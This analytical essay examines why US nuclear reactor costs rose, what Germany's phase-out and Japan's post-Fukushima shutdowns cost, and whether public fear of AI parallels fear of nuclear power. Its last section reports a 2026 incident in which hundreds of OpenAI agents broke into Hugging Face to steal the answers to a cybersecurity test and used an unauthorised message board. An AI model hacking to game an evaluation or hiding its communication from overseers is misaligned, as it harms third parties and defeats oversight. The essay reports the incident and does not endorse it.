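Eash-Gates and colleagues are less optimistic about standardisation. They examined the four standard designs that American utilities built in the largest numbers and found that costs rose within each. The first plant was the cheapest in three of the four. The two findings can both be right, because a standard design saves money only if it is kept the same from plant to plant. Plants with the same reactor often had different owners, builders, sites and equipment, and rules changed while utilities were building them.

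Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35% a decade earlier. Inflation mostly explains how this fits with the finding that only a quarter of the real increase came from financing and other effects of time. Lenders charged high rates partly to make up for the falling value of money, and in five of the years from 1971 to 1981 inflation was higher than the interest rate the analysts used. Utilities still had to raise the cash, however, and after 1981 real interest rates were high too.

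Weak demand made this harder. By 1982 utilities had about 33% more capacity than they needed to meet peak demand, up from 21% in 1973, so they had less reason to finish new plants quickly. Their finances had also worsened. Almost 80% of them had one of the top two credit ratings at the start of the 1970s, but fewer than a quarter did by 1981. A company in that position may slow construction to save money in the short term, even though the plant will cost more in the end.

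### Vogtle

The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were supposed to avoid these problems. They had a standard design, the AP1000, and the NRC's combined licence. Compared with a similar conventional reactor, the design needed about half as many safety valves and 87% less cable. Factories would make large modules for workers to assemble on site, and Westinghouse expected construction to take 36 months.

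The utilities expected to pay about $5,500 per kilowatt. Pielke puts the actual overnight cost at about $10,800 in 2023 dollars, or roughly $15,700 once financing and other costs are included. The two reactors cost about $35 billion in total. The owners of V.C. Summer, a sister project in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

Regulation caused some of the trouble. In 2009 the NRC decided that new reactors had to withstand the impact of a large airliner, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of its design. Westinghouse had to revise the containment building, and observers have blamed the change for delays and higher costs at both sites.

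Most of the problems that the Department of Energy identified in 2024 were failures of planning and workmanship. Pielke lists the department's findings:

- Components failed tests at rates of 40 to 80%, and workers had to redo them.
- Modules arrived late or incomplete.
- Construction started before engineers had done enough of the design.
- After a thirty-year gap in construction, the workforce had little experience.

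Even here, it is hard to separate the cost of the rules from the cost of mistakes. In 2012 the NRC found that steel reinforcing bars in the foundation of Vogtle's unit 3 did not match the approved design, and it took six months to agree on a solution. The licensing rules made the builders' mistake expensive to fix. Likewise, how often a component fails its tests depends on both the quality of the work and how strict the tests are. If strict rules helped to stop construction in the 1970s, they were also partly responsible for the lack of skilled workers in the 2010s.

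Some of these costs may not recur. Vogtle's unit 4 cost less to build than unit 3, and the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* attributes much of the overrun to causes specific to the project. The Energy Information Administration estimates that another large reactor would cost $7,821 per kilowatt before financing, a figure Pielke also cites. That would be more than a quarter cheaper than Vogtle, but still well above what Vogtle's owners originally expected to pay.

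### The argument over overnight costs

Lovering and colleagues collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all ever built. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend", because costs rose much more slowly in some countries than in the United States and fell in others. If this is right, American institutions caused much of the American increase. Two groups of researchers objected to the study within months.

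Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argued that leaving out interest hides one of the main risks of a technology that takes so long to build. They also questioned the original paper's data. The French figures, from the national auditors, left out about €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs out of €83 billion. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Much of the conclusion depended on them, because South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era.

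Koomey and colleagues agreed that Three Mile Island and the rules that followed it raised costs. But they argued that the industry was already in decline, noting that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues raised similar objections in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They also noticed that the number of South Korean reactors in the study varied from 24 to 28, depending on the page, and cited their own data on 180 reactors, which cost an average of 117% more than planned. The average overrun was 71% for hydroelectric dams and 1% for solar plants.

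Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics were mixing up different questions. A cost overrun is the amount by which a plant's final cost exceeds its estimate, while a cost trend is the change in cost between earlier and later plants. A country could have large overruns and no trend if its builders were equally overoptimistic every time. Lovering et al. also argued that interest rates and financial arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that including them would obscure any change in the cost of construction itself.

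Both sides are right about their main question, since a utility deciding whether to buy a reactor has to include interest, while a researcher who wants to know whether reactors now take more work to build should leave it out. But overnight cost understates the effect of safety rules, because a rule that delays a plant by three years also adds three years of interest. Including interest, as the critics want, would therefore make the rules look more expensive as well as making nuclear power look worse.

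The doubts about South Korea are harder to answer because other researchers cannot check whether the utility reported its costs accurately. They can check the calculations, now that the Breakthrough Institute has published the data.

### Costs in other countries

Pielke compares five countries, converting costs to 2010 dollars:

| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
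| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, nearly $11,000 for the costliest plants finished after Three Mile Island | Changes during construction, many designs, many owners |
| France | Rose modestly within each series of reactors, and more with each new series | One state utility, but increasingly complex designs |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 for most plants begun up to the late 1970s, then $2,200–5,700 | Larger reactors from the 1980s |
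| South Korea | About $3,500 in 1972, $1,690 in 1997, then up to about $2,060 | One utility repeating a standard design |
| China | About $5,180 for an early plant, about $1,300 for the latest | Domestic suppliers, stable policy, state finance |

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. Plants whose parts came mostly from Chinese suppliers tended to be cheaper, and some Chinese components cost half as much as imported ones. China usually builds a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States.

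Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation, which is different from lax regulation. China sped up its adoption of advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and its costs did not soar. This fits the American evidence that changing the rules during construction is especially expensive. But China also had cheap state loans, guaranteed prices and a large workforce that never stopped building, and any of these could have hidden the cost of extra safety.

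Flamanville 3, France's worst recent result, cost even more than Liu and colleagues first showed. Their published chart put the reactor at $4,000 per kilowatt, the lowest of several estimates. In a correction, they explained that a "greater than" sign had dropped out of the chart and that French auditors now put the cost at more than $10,000 per kilowatt.

These comparisons make it hard to argue that reactors must always become more expensive. They are much less useful for measuring the effect of American safety rules, because ownership, finance, wages and suppliers also differed. Pielke concludes that the American cost increase was a "policy choice", but he includes the failure to standardise designs and maintain an industry among those choices. A government could have changed those policies without relaxing any safety rules.

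### Can anyone put a number on it?

| Source | What it shows | Why it does not give the share due to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Information Administration | Three quarters of the real increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land | It had no direct measure of regulation |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues, whole plant | Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase from 1976 to 1987 | Indirect costs also include management, taxes and temporary buildings |
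| Eash-Gates and colleagues, containment | Direct safety interference caused about 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 | It covers one structure and leaves out indirect costs |
| Paik and Schriver | Rules raised costs substantially between 1967 and 1974 | Later writers report the size of the effect as either 70% or 176% |
| Komanoff | New standards added equipment, paperwork and rework in the 1970s | The overall estimate came from an industry group |
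| Lovering and colleagues | Plants finished after Three Mile Island had a median cost 2.8 times higher | Slow and badly run plants were more likely to be in the later group |
| Liu and colleagues | Costs fell in China while rules were stable | Finance, suppliers and ownership also differed |

No one can give a defensible percentage from this evidence. The most detailed figures start in 1976, after orders had collapsed, and the estimates for earlier years conflict.

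Better data would not fully solve the problem, because the causes multiplied each other's effects. In the job whose cost rose from $100 to $300, for example, new rules might have doubled the hours while poor management raised the cost of each hour by half. Without the rules, the job would have cost $150, so the increase would have been 75% smaller. Without the poor management, it would have cost $200, so the increase would have been 50% smaller. One person could therefore be right to blame the rules for 75% of the increase while another is right to blame management for 50%.

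Safety rules must have raised costs substantially, since builders had to redo finished work and document thousands of small changes. Even Komanoff, a critic of nuclear power, thought so. But the rules can hardly explain the whole increase, because crews lost more time waiting for materials and tools than redoing work, and some utilities built much more cheaply than others under the same regulator.

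If safety rules accounted for a third of the rise from $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt, measured by the logarithmic method, a plant begun in 1974 or 1975 would have cost roughly $1,890 per kilowatt without them. If they accounted for half, it would have cost roughly $1,470. Either saving might have prevented some cancellations. But a reactor would still have cost at least twice as much as in 1967, and utilities would have been trying to pay for it just as growth in demand slowed.

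## What the retreat from nuclear power cost, and what caution bought

The fourth claim in the nuclear warning is that the country lost more from the halt than it gained in safety. The best evidence comes from Germany, which closed working reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Researchers could see which power plants replaced them and how much those plants polluted. American losses are harder to estimate because nobody knows how many more reactors utilities would have built or what those reactors would have cost.

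### Germany's phase-out

Before 2011, nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity. A centre-left government had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government postponed the last closures until the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down. Merkel's government cancelled the extensions three days later and went back to the 2022 deadline about three months after that. Poberejsky and Gex point out that scientists had not yet had time to assess the accident. Eight of the 17 German reactors closed in 2011, two more by 2017, and the last in April 2023.

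Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, estimate that the policy cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution killed more people. An earlier working paper with the same title, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), sets out the method:

1. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of German power plants, along with demand, weather and fuel prices, so that it could predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions.
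2. They ran the model for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once without.
3. They multiplied the difference in each plant's output by its emission rates, and used earlier European research to convert the extra pollution into deaths.

Nuclear output was lower by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Hard coal filled more than half of the gap, and imports and gas filled most of the rest. The working paper estimates that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It values each death at $7.9 million, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying.

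| Effect of the phase-out | Cost in billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher running costs | 1.6 |
| Lower accident and waste costs | −0.2 |
| Total (after rounding) | 12.2 |

That total was worth about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates, so the published estimate is at least a quarter lower. The often-repeated figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier version and may be too high.

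The working paper also used a second method, comparing the plants' output with readings from nearby pollution monitors. This put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths a year. But this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5% of the population, and pollution from a tall chimney travels much further.

*Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown* (Renuart and Li, 2024) compares Germany's pollution with a weighted average of other European countries, about two thirds Sweden and one third France in the preferred version. German emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by about 7% between 2010 and 2015, while emissions in the comparison group fell by about 14%. The direction agrees with the German study. The size of the gap is less reliable because the national totals include emissions from cars and factories, and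 anything else that set Germany apart after 2010 would also affect them.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives a higher estimate of 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year over 15 years. The two estimates are closer than they look, especially since WePlanet's includes years after all the reactors had closed.

A critic named Delucchi told Grist that everyone already knew coal probably did more harm than nuclear power. He thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. His objection limits what the estimate can show, but doesn't weaken it. An existing reactor needs little more than fuel and staff, so closing it wastes money already spent, but whether to build a new one depends on its price.

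### How likely would an accident have to be?

Germany also avoided some risk of a nuclear disaster. Jarvis and colleagues asked how likely a disaster would have to be for the phase-out to pay for itself. They assumed the reactors would otherwise have closed in the same order, ten years later. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore break even if, without it, Germany would have faced a one-in-three chance of a disaster that costly during those years.

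The same calculation gives a chance of roughly 10% to 25% with the published range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Both figures are far above any plausible estimate of the risk. The working paper cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years across all the world's reactors. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years was about 1% at most.

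A German accident could have been worse than Fukushima. If it had cost ten times as much, or about twice Germany's annual economic output, a chance of about 1% of such an accident would be enough for the phase-out to break even on the lowest published estimate of its cost. Someone could therefore defend the phase-out by combining that estimate with the highest estimate of the accident rate and a disaster of that size. Jarvis and colleagues accept that an extremely risk-averse policymaker might choose to close the reactors, but they doubt that such risk aversion explains Germany's decision.

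Other changes to the assumptions matter less. If the closures led Germany to build more wind and solar power, the working paper's total falls from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Valuing each life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million roughly halves the original total. Multiplying the external cost of accidents and waste by ten raises the benefit of the closures to only $2 billion.

Germany is also the clearest case in which fear caused the loss. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 changed nothing about Germany's reactors, but about 250,000 people joined protests in the days and weeks after it. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Fear may not be the only cause, since the earlier government had chosen the same deadline without an accident to prompt it.

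### Japan after Fukushima

Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors and has since restarted some of them. According to Jarvis and colleagues' summary of research by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, electricity prices then rose, people used less electricity, and substantially more of them died during very cold weather. Pollution from replacement plants killed people in Germany, but in Japan the harm also came from people being unable or unwilling to pay for heat.

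Caution was easier to defend in Japan than in Germany, because the accident had exposed a real fault. The Fukushima plant had a 5.7-metre sea wall, and the waves that struck the coast were up to 14 metres high. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre wall, and it shut down safely. The chairman of the official investigation called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and said people could have foreseen and prevented it. Any regulator would want to check the other plants after that. If Japan overcorrected, it did so by keeping safe plants closed for years after the checks could have finished.

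### Chernobyl and the missing reactors

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, try to measure the harm done by not building reactors. They counted the reactors operating each year in 34 countries and found that growth in that number fell sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The average democracy added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before. Using satellite measurements of air pollution, they estimate that the slowdown has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They caution against taking the global figure literally.

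The American figure is especially doubtful. Makarin and colleagues counted reactors when they started operating, often a decade or more after a utility ordered them. Because American utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, the number of new ones was bound to fall in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. The figure is also implausibly large, at about 3.7 million years of life lost annually. Even if each death took 20 years of life, that would mean about 185,000 American deaths a year.

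Makarin and colleagues also found that fossil fuel interests, alongside public fear, contributed to the retreat from nuclear power. After Chernobyl, but not before, American politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power, particularly when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear power, but did not talk more about health in general. Fossil fuel producers had a financial interest in the outcome. In Germany, the phase-out raised operating profits at hard coal plants by 64%, according to the 2020 working paper.

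The halt also kept older plants running, and Makarin and colleagues found that older plants have more accidents. Engineers expect core damage 3 to 60 times per 100 million reactor-years in the newest designs and about 1,000 times in older ones. Makarin and colleagues could not put a value on the meltdowns that the halt may have prevented, so their estimate includes the halt's harms but not this possible benefit.

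### How much did the United States lose?

The AI Impacts estimate is simple enough to check line by line. Jeffrey Heninger, its main author, starts with American electricity use of about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year and supposes that an additional 20% of it switches to nuclear power. He assumes that, under better regulation, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and about the same as gas. He takes the death rates from Our World in Data and values carbon dioxide at $51 a ton.

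| | Nuclear replaces coal | Nuclear replaces gas |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity switched | 800 terawatt-hours | 800 terawatt-hours |
| Saving on electricity | 800 million MWh × $20 = $16 billion | About zero |
| Deaths avoided each year | 800 × 25 = 20,000 | 800 × 3 = 2,400 |
| Carbon dioxide avoided | 640 million tons | 400 million tons |
| Value of the carbon dioxide | $33 billion | $20 billion |

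In this calculation, nuclear power itself causes about 24 deaths a year. The death rate AI Impacts uses for coal, 25 per terawatt-hour, looks reasonable, at least for Europe. The German working paper attributes about 80% of its extra deaths to hard coal, which works out at about 31 per terawatt-hour.

The price of nuclear electricity is a much weaker assumption. Heninger bases it partly on Devanney's claim that reactors could supply electricity for as little as $30 per megawatt-hour. Heninger also calculates a price of $60 by starting from a current American cost of about $150, assuming that construction accounts for 80% of it, and cutting construction costs to a quarter to match South Korea's. But South Korea's costs are disputed, and nobody has shown that lighter rules alone would bring American costs down that far.

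The result depends heavily on the price of nuclear electricity. At $150 per megawatt-hour, against about $60 for gas, 800 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity would cost an extra $72 billion a year. The benefits of replacing gas would be worth only about $39 billion, with each death valued at $7.9 million. Replacing coal would still be worthwhile, because the benefits of about $190 billion would exceed the extra cost of about $32 billion.

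The losses therefore depend heavily on which fuel the missing reactors would have replaced. Coal supplied 45% of American electricity in 2010 but only 20% in 2022, while the share from gas grew from 24% to 40%. The coal column is therefore a better guide to the losses of earlier decades, and the gas column to current losses. Both columns measure how useful cheap nuclear power would have been, but not how much of it the country would have had if people had been less afraid.

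Poberejsky and Gex do try to estimate the effect of a single frightening event. They conclude that without the Three Mile Island accident, the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020, along with 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide. The estimate combines three steps:

1. They start from the 200 extra reactors suggested by their comparison with other countries.
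2. They apply the same method to nuclear patents and conclude that the accident discouraged research. Because patents and reactor size had grown together in the past, they infer that reactors would now be about three times as powerful.
3. They combine the two results, which gives a nuclear fleet large enough to supply 94% of the grid. Coal disappears by 2002 and gas by 2010.

The second step is very hard to believe. The largest reactors were approaching 1.5 gigawatts in the late 1970s, and countries that kept building them, such as France and China, have not come close to tripling that size. Patents and reactor size may have grown together because the industry was expanding.

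Without the second step, 200 extra reactors of one gigawatt each would generate about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year. At the death rates AI Impacts uses, they would save about 39,000 lives a year if they replaced coal, or about 4,700 if they replaced gas. Even these estimates are probably too high, because the figure of 200 reactors likely exaggerates the accident's effect.

### What caution bought

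Only one of these studies tests whether slower licensing was associated with safer plants. Benson found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reports of minor safety incidents each month, after controlling for a reactor's age, its technical features, and economic and political conditions. Reactors licensed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling waited an average of 21 months, and those under review at the time waited an average of 46. If the relationship holds for an increase that large, the longer wait would be associated with about 27% fewer reports of minor incidents.

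Like Benson's results on delays, this is only a correlation. Plants with long reviews often took a long time to build too, which may have given their builders time to learn from problems elsewhere. But regulators may have spent longest on the most troubled plants, in which case the true benefit would be larger than it looks. Minor incidents are also an imperfect guide to meltdowns, which are too rare to count the same way.

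The accident rates from Wheatley and colleagues give a rough idea of what preventing a meltdown is worth. Spread across the world's 441 reactors, they imply one Fukushima-scale accident for every 38,000 to 95,000 years of reactor operation. If each accident costs $750 billion, the expected cost is $8 million to $20 million per reactor per year, or $1 to $2.50 per megawatt-hour. That fits the range of €1 to €4 that Jarvis and colleagues cite for accidents and waste together.

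These are the risks that remain after decades of precautions. If American reactors would have been twice as dangerous without the precautions, the precautions are worth roughly $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion a year across the 94 reactors now operating. If the reactors would have been ten times as dangerous, the precautions are worth about $7 billion to $17 billion a year. No one knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the top of the second range is about as large as the $16 billion saving on electricity in the AI Impacts estimate.

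But a precaution that prevents a reactor from being built can easily do more harm than it prevents. A one-gigawatt reactor that replaces coal prevents about 200 deaths a year, which would be worth about $1.6 billion. If it replaces gas, it prevents about 24, worth about $190 million. A tenfold reduction in accident risk would be worth less than either, at $70 million to $180 million per reactor. These figures leave out construction costs, so they apply only to a reactor that could compete on price. For such a reactor, a safety rule was worthwhile if the utility still built the plant, but it usually did more harm than good if the utility burned coal instead.

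### Do very small doses of radiation matter?

The value of caution also depends on whether the linear no-threshold model is right. Supporters argue that radiation can damage DNA and that a single damaged cell can start a cancer. They also point out that among people who received higher doses, cancer rates rose roughly in proportion to the dose. Critics reply that cells repair much of the damage, so a small dose spread over years may do far less harm than the model predicts, or none.

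A common rule of thumb based on the model is one fatal cancer for every 2,000 person-rem. The doses around Three Mile Island totaled 2,000 to 4,000 person-rem, so the model predicts one or two deaths. If doses that small are harmless, the accident killed nobody.

The same arithmetic applies to routine protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example ceiling of $5,200 per person-rem works out to about $10 million per death prevented, similar to what governments spend to save lives elsewhere. If the doses are harmless, the money buys no safety, and every shield a plant installs to reduce them is an overcorrection.

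After a large accident, the dispute over low doses of radiation matters more for the cost of the response than for the cost of cancer. Estimates of the cancers that Fukushima will cause range from zero to a few hundred, according to AI Impacts. Three hundred deaths at $7.9 million each would come to about $2.4 billion, less than 1% of the lowest estimate of the accident's cost, $330 billion. Much of the rest pays for cleaning up and for compensating people who had to leave. If low doses are harmless, Japan could have moved fewer people and cleaned less land. AI Impacts notes that most of the deaths in its figure for nuclear power came from the evacuation around Fukushima, and wonders whether it is fair to blame the accident for them. A better understanding of low doses could therefore reduce the cost of accidents even if they remained just as frequent.

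The answer hardly changes the death toll from burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. Even if the nuclear death rate were 100 times what AI Impacts assumes, it would equal the rate for gas and be about an eighth of the rate for coal.

Someone who rejects the model for radiation has less reason to reject the estimates for air pollution, which also add up small risks across many people but rest on more direct evidence. The German working paper relies partly on a European project that followed more than 350,000 people and found that death rates rose by 7% for every 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. Those people were breathing ordinary European air, so researchers did not have to extrapolate as far as they do from high doses of radiation to very low ones.

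### The balance for the United States

Fear explains only part of the shortfall in US nuclear power that AI Impacts estimated, because it produced only some of the safety rules, and those rules caused only some of the rise in costs. No study has measured fear's share. As an illustration, if it were a quarter of the shortfall, or 200 terawatt-hours a year, fear would have caused about 5,000 deaths a year when coal filled the gap, or about 600 when gas did.

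Public fear also accounts for some of nuclear power's safety. But engineers wanted many of the most useful precautions anyway, including better emergency cooling and operator training. The rules that only a frightened public would have demanded probably prevented less harm.

The fourth claim is therefore well supported for Germany, where coal replaced reactors that were already running. It is probably also true of the United States in the decades when coal was the main alternative, as long as utilities could have built reactors for close to the price of coal plants. It is much weaker for the years since gas became cheap. New American reactors now cost so much that replacing gas with nuclear power would lose money even after counting the lives saved and the carbon dioxide avoided. The case for a recent loss therefore depends on the third claim, that the rules made reactors so expensive.

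## Whether fear of AI resembles fear of nuclear power

Many Americans think AI could cause a catastrophe, and most distrust the companies building it, much as many came to distrust the nuclear industry. But far more expect it to take jobs than expect it to cause extinction, and very few treat it as a leading political issue. Another difference is that nuclear experts mostly reassured the public, while some of the most frightening claims about AI come from people who develop it.

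### AI on the scales of dread and unknown risk

The 1978 study that first measured dread risk and unknown risk did not include AI among its 30 hazards, and the 2013 replication used the same list, so neither has a score for AI to compare with nuclear power's. But polls have covered lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, which are both central to dread. In an October 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 63% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity.

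AI probably ranks high on unknown risk too. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that people viewed AI science more negatively than climate science or science in general, and worried most about unintended consequences.

An older YouGov poll allows a rough comparison between fear of AI and fear of nuclear weapons, though not nuclear power. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, and 70% were concerned that nuclear weapons would. Among people who never used AI, the figures were 37% and 69%.

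Some fears of AI have no nuclear counterpart. Dong and Conway surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including judges, doctors and religious workers. People feared AI more in jobs that seemed to need human qualities they thought it lacked. Someone might therefore dread an AI judge but feel relaxed about an AI journalist, and a single score for fear of AI would hide that difference. Part of the fear may also have little to do with AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that people who find one technology threatening tend to find others threatening too.

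### What people worry about

Concern about AI rose between 2021 and 2023 and then levelled off. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 but the same as in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, concern has kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 55%.

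Job loss is the most widespread worry. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expect this over the next ten years. Far fewer people expect AI to cause human extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, and 27% thought it likely.

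Other worries are also more common than fear of extinction. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. (Electricity bills are a separate grievance, which people direct at data centres.)

Experiments also suggest that extinction concerns people less than more immediate harms do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present-day harms than about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children mobilised them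 most, and messages about extinction least.

Each of these fears leads to different rules. Someone afraid of a catastrophe may want limits on frontier models, while someone afraid of unemployment may want a jobs guarantee, which would not stop anyone from training a model.

Most Americans already want more regulation, and they wanted it before the alarm of September 2026:

- 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
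- 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March.
- 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), from August.

The public has little trust in businesses or the government to ensure that AI is used responsibly. Gallup found that 27% of respondents trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), two thirds doubted that the government would make sure people used AI appropriately, and 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

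This concern has had little political weight. Only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks this could change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

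### The alarm of September 2026

The alarm began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At first it looked like the work of one or two agents. In late August, METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, published an investigation showing that about 700 had taken part over six days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had also swapped more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

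Two weeks later, attention shifted from hacking to human extinction. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years helping train models there and at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

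*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger had also said current risks were low and that his estimate applied to a future without proper safeguards. News outlets around the world ran the story within a day, and some left these qualifications out of their headlines, as Fox Business did with *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). The theory of social amplification predicts this kind of change.

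On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in an essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman agreed that companies should slow down. He also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as Reece (2026) noted in *Pacing the frontier*.

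Politicians and pollsters responded within days. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules. Landymore (2026) based the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. "Terrified" may be too strong, since The Argument had found that many people believe this without treating it as urgent.

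It is hard to tell how much the alarm changed public opinion, because pollsters asked different questions. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, advises caution in interpreting such surveys, and these four results show why:

| Source | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Central | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
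| The Argument | May–June 2026 | AI is likely to cause human extinction (registered voters) | 27% |
| Common Dreams | September 2026 | They fear AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The first two questions sound almost the same, yet one got nearly twice as many positive answers as the other. Repeating the same question is a better test of whether opinion has changed. Quinnipiac University found at the end of September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, though people may have become more worried about extinction.

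The official response was much weaker than the one after Three Mile Island, when licensing stopped. On 19 September, President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the existing justice system could deal with any wrongdoing. Rao (2026) reports in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that calls for regulation had grown by early October, but the White House showed little interest.

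### Was it a panic?

Andrew Sharp, a technology writer, thinks fear of AI resembles fear of nuclear power. In *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), he calls anxiety about AI rational but the ten days of discussion "absurd and irresponsible". He argues that the Hugging Face attack did very little damage and that people would have many chances to stop a malicious AI. Building a biological weapon is difficult, launching nuclear weapons takes several people, and most large banks keep offline backups. He also notes that in 2019 Amodei and his colleagues thought GPT-2, a primitive language model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release.

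Sharp's examples are useful against vague predictions of doom because they force people to explain how a disaster would happen, but they are less reassuring about whether humans would notice in time. The public didn't learn for about a month that hundreds of agents, rather than one or two, had attacked Hugging Face.

Michael Lind argues instead, in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, and that existing laws can handle them with some changes. He cites Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as unlikely allies. But in the post he quotes, Khan also wrote that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", so she supports his case less than he suggests. And a law that punishes a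 company after an accident may deter carelessness, but it can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company.

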